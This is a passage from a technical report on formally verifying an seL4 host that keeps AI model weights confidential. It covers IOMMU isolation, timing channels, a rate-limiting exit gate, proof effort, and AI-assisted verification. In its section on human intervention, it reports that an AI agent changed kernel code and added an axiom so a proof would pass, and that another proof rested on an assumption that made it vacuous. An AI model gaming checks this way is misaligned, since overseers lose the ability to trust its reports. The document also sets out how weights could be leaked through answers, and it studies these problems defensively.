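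An IOMMU could stop this. As Qiu and Mao (2023), in *IOMMU solutions for seL4*, explain, it gives devices a virtual address space of their own. It looks up each address that a device uses in a page table, and blocks the access if the table doesn't allow it. The assumption that no device uses DMA could then give way to a weaker one:

if device d belongs to domain D, then d can read only pages that D may read, and write only pages that D may write

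Someone would have to prove several things about the configuration before relying on this:

- *Ownership.* Each device belongs to one domain, and its table gives it no more access than that domain has.
- *Control.* No domain and no device can change the tables or the IOMMU's settings.
- *Start-up.* No device can use DMA before the tables are in place.
- *Removal.* Before the kernel gives a page to another domain, it deletes the page from the device's table, clears any copy of the entry that the IOMMU has cached, and waits for transfers that have already begun.
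- *Completeness.* All accesses go through the IOMMU. The switches that connect PCI devices can pass data straight from one device to another, so the configuration has to prevent this.

Such a proof is easier because the host's structure is fixed. The kernel can fill in the tables once, at start-up, and never has to remove a page. The device bugs found during the proofs of Hyperkernel and SeKVM all involved access that changed while the system was running.

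Confining the GPUs in this way also avoids having to model their internals. seL4's theorem already holds whatever the programs in a domain do within their access rights. If the IOMMU restricts the GPUs to the GPU domain's pages, a proof could treat them as more such programs, and separation between domains would no longer depend on the GPUs' closed firmware. This works only because no other domain uses the GPUs. If two customers shared a GPU, the proof would again depend on how the GPU separates them.

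The confidentiality theorem would still need a new model of the machine. In the model Murray and colleagues used, only the running partition acts between two timer ticks, and what a program does next depends only on its registers and the memory it can read. A GPU keeps writing to memory during the front end's time slice, and its driver reads device registers that the model doesn't contain. The new model would have to treat a device's state as part of its domain's secrets and let the device act at any time.

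### How far IOMMU verification has come

Parts of such a model exist. Kaashoek and Zeldovich model a disk controller that uses DMA while eight cores run, and they log every write to memory and whether a core or a device made it. In such a log, a write to a shared page by another core looks much the same as a write by a device, so one model might serve for both DMA and separate kernels on several cores. However, they did not prove noninterference. Their disk driver is also part of the xv6 kernel and of the proof, whereas the GPU driver in this design is a large, unverified program.

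SeKVM's proof comes closer in one respect, because it establishes confidentiality for a core that controls an IOMMU. In 2023, Qiu and Mao presented work on supporting Arm's IOMMU in seL4, but seL4 still has no verified configuration with an IOMMU.

Other researchers have proved that particular boards can keep devices out of protected memory. *Sockeye* (2025) proves that one setting on the Raspberry Pi Pico 2 reserves a region of memory for secure software on a single core, so neither the DMA engine nor the other core can reach it. Another proof covers the XU5 board, where software can lock the memory protection with a register that accepts only one write. The isolation then lasts even if the code that configures it has bugs. A lock like this would suit a host whose tables never change. These proofs depend heavily on accurate documentation, and one result for the Pico 2 rests on an assumption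 that contradicts the manual but agreed with the researchers' tests.

A host without an IOMMU could rely on verified drivers, which never give a device a forbidden address. *Formally Verified Isolation of DMA* (Haglund, 2022) provides a general framework for such proofs. The framework contains the theorems common to all DMA controllers, so the user only has to prove what is specific to one controller. The paper applies the framework to a USB controller.

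This approach is realistic for a network card. In the seL4 Foundation's abstracts, Podhradsky of Galois reports verifying an existing Ethernet driver, together with a device model that the team derived from Intel's datasheet. The team replaced the seL4 system calls with stand-ins with only minimal specifications. In the same collection, Murphy of UNSW warns that datasheets are often wrong or incomplete, and wants to derive device models from the hardware's design files instead, which requires a chip with an open design.

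Newly written drivers can also be much smaller. Trustworthy Systems' *Research on Device Drivers* describes an seL4 Ethernet driver that has fewer than 600 lines, while the Linux driver for the same device has nearly 5,000. But the only GPU support it lists is for two-dimensional graphics, and that support relies on a Linux driver in a virtual machine. For GPUs that run large models, an IOMMU is the only practical choice.

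It wouldn't solve every problem with an unverified driver. The seL4 Foundation warns that on some processors, a driver can halt the whole system by writing to a read-only device register. A halt threatens the availability of the service more than the secrecy of the weights. A small verified program that checks the driver's writes could prevent it.

### Less sharing, fewer timing channels

The design already avoids the worst timing problem of a public cloud, where a stranger can rent a virtual machine on the same hardware. But the front end still shares a processor with the loader. While the loader decrypts the weights, its memory accesses push some of the front end's data out of the cache. In its next time slice, the front end can time its own accesses and learn something about what the loader did. This channel may be far too slow to leak a weight file but fast enough to leak a 256-bit key,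 so the loader should erase the key as soon as it finishes decrypting.

Moving the front end to its own core separates the caches closest to the cores, but the two domains would still share the larger caches and the connection to memory. Moving it to another machine ends that sharing too, so only the times at which messages arrive could still leak information. The GPU host could hide most of this timing by sending its answers at fixed intervals. This protection comes from separate hardware and doesn't need a kernel proof, but it requires an extra machine and makes every answer wait for the next interval.

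Heiser's group has developed *time protection* for domains that must share a processor. According to Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, the kernel must handle every piece of hardware state that can affect speed in one of two ways. It can divide the state between domains, as with large caches, or reset the state at each switch and then wait until a fixed time, so that the duration of the reset reveals nothing.

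Hardware is the main obstacle. In tests that Ge published in 2019, the x86 and Arm processors had no instructions to reset much of the state inside a core, and sometimes no way to turn off the feature involved. The x86 processor couldn't clear its smallest caches without clearing all the others, which is slow. Cheshire, an experimental RISC-V platform that GPU servers don't use, now has the missing functions. One instruction resets the state in the core and waits until a set time, and software can divide the large cache into parts of different sizes and clear each one separately.

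seL4 has a related problem, because a partition can make a system call just before its slice ends and so delay the next partition. Murray and colleagues suggest refusing kernel services near the end of each slice. The kernel would have to stop accepting calls early enough for the longest one to finish, so this remedy needs a reliable upper bound on how long a call can take. Heiser's group is re-establishing its analysis of such bounds for a 64-bit RISC-V version of the kernel.

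Sison (2026), in *Where are we with Time Protection?*, reports that as of September the RISC-V proofs for the kernel's specification and its C code were both unfinished. The group first planned to record every memory address the kernel touches. But many existing proofs rely on parts of the kernel's state staying the same, and the new record kept changing. More than 685 places in the proofs still needed repair when the group changed its approach. It now tries to prove that the kernel's references never point outside a fixed set of addresses, which should leave the older proofs mostly intact.

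These proofs concern domains that don't communicate at all, but the domains of a weight server have to. Even one-way communication is hard to protect. When the loader reads the encrypted weight file from memory it shares with the front end, it changes what is in the cache. The front end can then find out which parts of the file the loader has read, although the policy forbids any flow from the loader to the front end.

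Sison summarises tests by Sethu of ways to prevent this on existing hardware. Copying the data between separate buffers closed the channel but added 19% to 34% overhead per page. Setting aside part of the cache for shared data wasted space, since typical Arm boards can divide the cache into only 16 parts. Filling the cache with other data after each use still leaked information if the buffer was too large. The copying overhead would matter little on a host that loads its weights once and then runs for weeks, but nobody has yet verified that communication of this kind is free of timing channels.

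### Software that is allowed to read the weights

Even if every assumption about the kernel and the hardware held, the GPU domain would contain the plaintext weights and have permission to send answers to the front end. An attacker who found a suitable bug in the inference program could use a malformed prompt to take over the program and make it send pieces of the weights as answers. The isolation theorem doesn't rule this out, because the weights would leave by the permitted route. It also doesn't rule out bugs in the GPU driver or the domain's copy of Linux, both of which can access the weights.

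Proving all this software correct is not realistic for now. It is more practical to add a *gate*, a small program between the GPU domain and the front end that every answer has to pass through. In the seL4 Foundation's abstracts, Ruef, of the Institute for Defense Analyses, describes a similar arrangement that lets a user interact with a display in a different security domain. A minimal broker on seL4 is the only software with access to both sides.

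The gate could limit leaks without interpreting the answers. It could accept only plain text, cut off answers above a certain length and release them at fixed times. One could then prove that at most a certain number of bits leave the host in a given period. This is easier to prove than noninterference, because it is a property of single runs. It still limits an attacker, who can tell apart at most 2ⁿ sets of weights after receiving n bits at fixed times, however the GPU domain encodes the weights.

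The limit has to be low to be useful. Suppose an answer can have up to 2,000 bytes and the host sends 100 answers a second. A GPU domain that filled every answer with weights could send out 100 GB in about six days. If each client could receive only ten answers a minute, a single client would need about nine and a half years to receive that much, but an attacker with 500 accounts would need only a week. The gate can't detect weights encoded in text that looks like an answer.

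### Around the GPU domain or at the exit?

The owner can therefore put the proved boundary in two places.

| | Around the GPU domain | At the exit |
|---|---|---|
| Main attack it stops | a hostile front end reads the weights from memory or through a device | a hostile GPU domain sends out the weights quickly |
| What it can't stop | the GPU domain sends weights as answers | the GPU domain hides weights in answers, within the limit |
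| What someone has to prove | the kernel and the IOMMU configuration, with devices and several cores | the gate and the kernel beneath it |
| What the owner has to trust | everything in the GPU domain | that no other route leads out |

On a single machine, the gate works only if the other boundary also holds, because otherwise the GPU domain could have a device send data past the gate. Running the gate on a separate machine avoids this dependence. The GPU host's only data cable would lead to the gate machine, and the front end would be beyond it. The owner would have to disconnect every other route, including the management controller's network port. The encrypted weights could arrive on a local disk.

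A gate machine could satisfy seL4's assumptions much more easily than a GPU host could. It needs only one core, its channels never change, and its drivers can poll. The 100 answers a second in the example come to 1.6 megabits a second. A simple link could carry that while the processor copies the data itself, so the ban on DMA could also hold. Trustworthy Systems lists its drivers for two such links, serial and SPI, as mature. The owner could also choose a 32-bit Arm board, for which seL4's proofs extend to the initial setup and the binary. Long prompts, images and video would need a faster link, probably with DMA. An attacker who had taken over the drivers on both sides of the gate could still use the board's caches to signal between them.

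A proof about the gate program would also need a result that the seL4 proofs lack. The gate has to wait for the next answer with a system call that returns only when another program sends a signal. The kernel's manual describes what a program can expect from this call, but Sison points out that nobody has proved that the formal specification agrees with the manual. Sison's group found no other project that had proved this kind of agreement for calls that wait for another program. The group's own proofs for some cases were almost complete in mid-2026.

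If the owner controls the building, the exit is the better place for a first proof because its program is small, most of the assumptions hold by configuration, and the limit on what leaves the host still applies even if the inference software has many bugs. On a rented server, the operator may be able to read the host's memory or connect another cable, so the owner also needs a boundary around the GPU domain. For now, that boundary would have to come from GPU confidential computing, which has no comparable proof.

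## How much work would a proof for a weight server take?

*seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) reports that proving the seL4 kernel functionally correct took about 20 person-years, compared with 2.2 for designing and writing it. About 9 of the 20 went into tools and libraries, many of which later proofs could reuse.

The confidentiality proof took Murray and colleagues another 51 person-months over 21 months:

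- about 26 for the confidentiality proofs themselves
- about 23 for making the specification more deterministic
- about 2 for the new scheduler.

Murray and colleagues say the correctness proof took 25 person-years, not 20, but they cite the 2009 paper for this figure, so the two numbers probably count the same work differently. Either way, proving confidentiality added roughly a fifth to the work of proving correctness. It added so little only because the correctness proof already existed, along with an integrity proof that had taken 10 person-months. Murray and colleagues estimate that proving confidentiality directly on the C code would have taken more than 25 person-years.

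### Which figures can be compared?

| System | What the lines prove | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Proof per line of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 (2009) | correctness | 8,700 | 200,000 | 23 |
| seL4 (2013) | confidentiality, given correctness | 8,830 | 27,756 | 3 |
| mCertiKOS (2016) | confidentiality, given correctness | 3,354 | 6,285 | 2 |
| Komodo (2017) | both | 2,710 | 18,655 | 7 |
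| NiStar (2018) | both | 3,155 | 716 | 0.2 |
| xv6 (2026) | correctness | 6,657 | 1.6 million | 240 |

The confidentiality figures for seL4 and mCertiKOS measure roughly the same thing, because each proof builds on an existing correctness proof in a proof assistant. mCertiKOS needed fewer lines of proof per line of code, but its policy is simpler because its processes can't communicate.

Most other comparisons between these numbers are misleading. The 200,000 lines for seL4 include libraries and automatically generated proofs. NiStar's 716 lines are only the invariants and relations that people supplied, because Z3 did the rest of the proof. That count excludes the work of designing a kernel that Z3 can verify. The xv6 proof is about the compiled binary. AI agents wrote it, and nobody had much reason to keep it short.

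Person-years are also a poor guide to how much work a new proof would take. Komodo took about two person-years, but its developers could use existing tools, and its monitor has less than a third as much code as seL4. Solver times of a few minutes don't include the year that Serval's developers spent trying to extend older tools. SeKVM's verified core has only 3,800 lines, but its proof has 34 layers and has to account for several processor cores.

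The models and proofs for AWS's Nitro Isolation Engine grew from about 260,000 lines in December 2025, according to Mulligan, to about 330,000 in 2026, according to Becker, Chong and colleagues. That is an increase of about 27% in well under a year, while both the engine and the coverage of its proof developed. The totals don't separate proofs about new functions from repairs to old proofs, and neither source gives the effort in person-years.

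### What makes a kernel proof expensive?

Proof effort is affected more by how much the parts of a kernel depend on each other than by the number of lines. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues proved more than 150 invariants for seL4, and every kernel operation has to preserve all of them. In the first stage of the correctness proof, invariants took 80% of the effort. If a new feature needs a new invariant, someone has to check it against the whole kernel, including code unrelated to the feature.

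Concurrency adds to the work because one core can break an invariant while another is reading the same data. The seL4 developers avoided most of this problem by verifying the kernel for one processor, with interrupts mostly off while the kernel runs. A GPU server has the problem because several cores and devices can write to memory at once. Each device also needs its own formal model, which may take longer to get right than the proof about its driver.

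The developers then have to maintain the proof. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues recorded what it cost to repair theirs after four kinds of change.

| Change to seL4 | Size of the change | Work to repair the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Local optimisations | small | low, roughly in proportion to the change |
| A system call that combines existing ones | one day to design and write | less than a person-week |
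| Interrupts, Arm page tables and address spaces | 37% more code in the prototype, and changes to 12% of the old code | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
| Temporary capabilities for replying to messages | less than 5% of the code | about 1 person-year |

The reply capabilities took a lot of work to verify because the kernel creates and deletes them during ordinary messages. Before they were added, the kernel created and deleted capabilities only under carefully controlled conditions, and many proofs relied on this. Adding devices and more cores to seL4's confidentiality proof would probably cause similar trouble, because the current model assumes that nothing else changes memory while a partition runs.

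A weight server can be designed to avoid some of this upkeep. GPU drivers and inference programs change often, and a proof that covered them would need repair after many updates. A boundary around the whole GPU domain lets the owner update this software without changing the proof, as long as the channels and the IOMMU settings stay the same.

### What AI can already prove about software

AI has greatly reduced the work of writing long proofs. As Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026), Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's AI model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof, which had 17 million lines in the proof assistant Lean, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Rubinstein (2026)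 confirmed a second version with only 76,000 lines in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, so the length of a machine-written proof is a poor measure of how hard the theorem is.

*Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports how often a model could prove given theorems about the seL4 kernel. A small model with 7 billion parameters, trained on explanations of about 200,000 steps from seL4's proofs, proved 51.67% of 660 theorems whose proofs were not in this training data. The best earlier result was 27.06%, by GPT-4 on a different set of 340 theorems. The model writes the whole proof at once, without seeing how Isabelle responds to each step, but it receives the relevant definitions and lemmas along with the theorem, so people had already worked out what to prove and in what order. The base model may also have seen seL4's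 public proofs before this training.

*KVerus* (2026) reports a success rate of 51.0% on Rust verification tasks that depend on several files, compared with 4.5% for a baseline that prompts a model repeatedly. The system also proved 23 previously unverified functions in the memory manager of Asterinas, a kernel written in Rust. The kernel's developers reviewed and accepted the 1,387 lines of proof, though people had to clean up some of the output and deal with incorrect specifications.

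Agents that can run the proof checker and keep trying for days have since done much more. Kaashoek and Zeldovich verified xv6 with Claude agents in 102 days, including the time to build the framework. If both researchers worked on it full time, that is less than seven person-months for a kernel about three quarters the size of seL4. Unlike the original seL4 proof, theirs covers several cores, DMA, boot code and assembly. They could build on an existing RISC-V model and logic for concurrent programs, and the seven months don't include the cost of running the agents, but these factors are too small to explain the difference from seL4's 20 person-years.

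Other projects have produced similar results. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), Hickey describes directing AI agents for five weeks to build and verify a chain of components from application code down to a RISC-V processor. No person reviewed the proofs. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (2026), Leip reports a proof about a Linux process running a complete 64-bit x86 program. This matters because many GPU servers have x86 processors. Leip notes that x86 is harder to model than RISC-V.

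Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest project by volume, in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, gives the length of the proofs as about 180 million lines, or about 600,000 per binary. The proofs show that the programs don't crash on any input of up to 64 MB.

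Claude could work on so many libraries partly because the specifications were easy to obtain. Each library already had tests that fed it random inputs, and software turned these tests into statements to prove. "The program does not crash" also means much the same thing for every library. Confidentiality has no such general specification, because who may learn what depends on the system and its owner.

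### Where people still had to step in

Kaashoek and Zeldovich wrote prompts totaling about three times the text of their paper. The agents were good at proving a clearly stated specification but bad at finding useful abstractions. When they verified the file system, for example, they described every function in terms of raw disk blocks, which made the proofs too complicated to finish. The researchers had to make the agents introduce files and directories as separate concepts. They also had to work out by hand which parts of the kernel own which shared data.

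Some failures were harder to notice. An agent that couldn't prove one function changed the kernel's code and added an axiom, when the real problem was a bug it had missed. Another proof was supposed to show that the file system survives a crash, but it assumed the machine gets a fresh copy of the disk at every restart, which made the theorem empty. An agent had recorded this assumption in a long design document, and the researchers learned of it only when they asked whether the work was finished.

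The slowest part was changing specifications that other proofs already used. Each attempt took about an hour, and agents spent days on several larger changes without making progress. This is a bad sign for confidentiality proofs, because 23 of the 51 person-months spent on seL4's went into changing the specification and repairing what depended on it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich did not attempt to prove noninterference.

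Other AI projects also found errors in code that had passed a proof checker. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), which covers security software written by agents, describes code for deriving cryptographic keys that passed every proof despite having values in the wrong order. An encoder that was correct for only one set of parameters also passed its proofs. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), agents wrote 44,653 lines of Isabelle and 87,245 lines of Rust to check the answers of automatic solvers. One of the verified checkers could still print the wrong verdict because of a fault in its output code. Finding such faults took independent review and further testing after the agents' own checks had passed.

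### Do cheap proofs change the outlook?

Hickey argues that verification used to add a lot of work but now saves work, because a proof checker lets one person direct many agents without reading everything they produce. Easier proofs also help with writing specifications. Kaashoek and Zeldovich sometimes asked an agent to prove a specification they expected to be wrong, because they could see from the failed attempt which cases they had missed.

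Upkeep should also take less work, though there is less evidence for this. Kaashoek and Zeldovich have moved their entire proof from Rocq to Lean, which would have been daunting by hand. Updates to the proof tools can break existing proofs, and *KVerus* lost less of its performance after such updates than an earlier system did. *VerusWeave* (2026) is a benchmark for repairing proofs about concurrent Rust programs, so better measurements may follow.

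Tolmach and Klaus (2026), however, argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved from finding proofs to writing specifications and models and choosing assumptions. They work for a company that sells formal verification, but the failures above support their argument. The Riemann hypothesis avoids this difficulty because it has a short statement that mathematicians have agreed on for more than a century, and it doesn't describe a physical object. A confidentiality theorem for a server has to include the policy, what an observer can see and a model of the hardware. Even for Komodo's small monitor, the specification that people had to trust was longer than the code.

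| Part of the work | What AI can help with | What shows that the result is right |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | finding and repairing it | the proof checker |
| Policy and permitted releases | drafting them and looking for loopholes | the owner's judgement |
| Observer's view | suggesting channels to include | experiments on the real machine |
| Processor and IOMMU model | writing it and generating tests | comparison with the hardware |
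| GPU firmware | inferring its behaviour from recorded traffic | source code or the manufacturer's help |

Testing a hardware model is harder for confidentiality than for correctness. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran short programs on an emulator, a RISC-V board and a simulated processor, and checked that their model allowed every result. But if the model allows a register to start with any value, the test passes even if the real register contains another program's secret. This is the refinement paradox applied to hardware. To find such a leak, testers would have to run each test with several secrets and compare the results. The disk tests also ran only on the emulator, because the board has no such device, so the device model was tested less against real hardware than the processor model was.

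### A rough estimate

A proof for the gate machine from the previous section would take the least work, because seL4's existing proofs cover the kernel, and both the gate program and the property to prove would be simple. A few people with AI agents could probably finish it within months, spending much of that time checking that the kernel's system calls behave as the gate program requires.

Proving a boundary around the GPU domain is a much larger project. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues expected that a second kernel like seL4 would need about 6 person-years of proof, since the tools now existed. Adding the 51 person-months for confidentiality brings the total to about 10 person-years by hand, not counting the work of modelling a second core, an IOMMU or a device. The xv6 project suggests that agents could do most of the correctness proof in months. No comparable result exists for noninterference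 on a machine with those components, so an estimate of a year or two for a small team is only a guess.

If several customers share a GPU, the proof also has to cover the firmware that separates them, and no sensible estimate of the work is possible. Agents could study recorded traffic much faster than Gu and colleagues did for the H100, but recordings show only how the firmware responded to particular commands. A proof has to cover every command an attacker could send, so this work can't properly begin until NVIDIA provides the source code or a complete specification.
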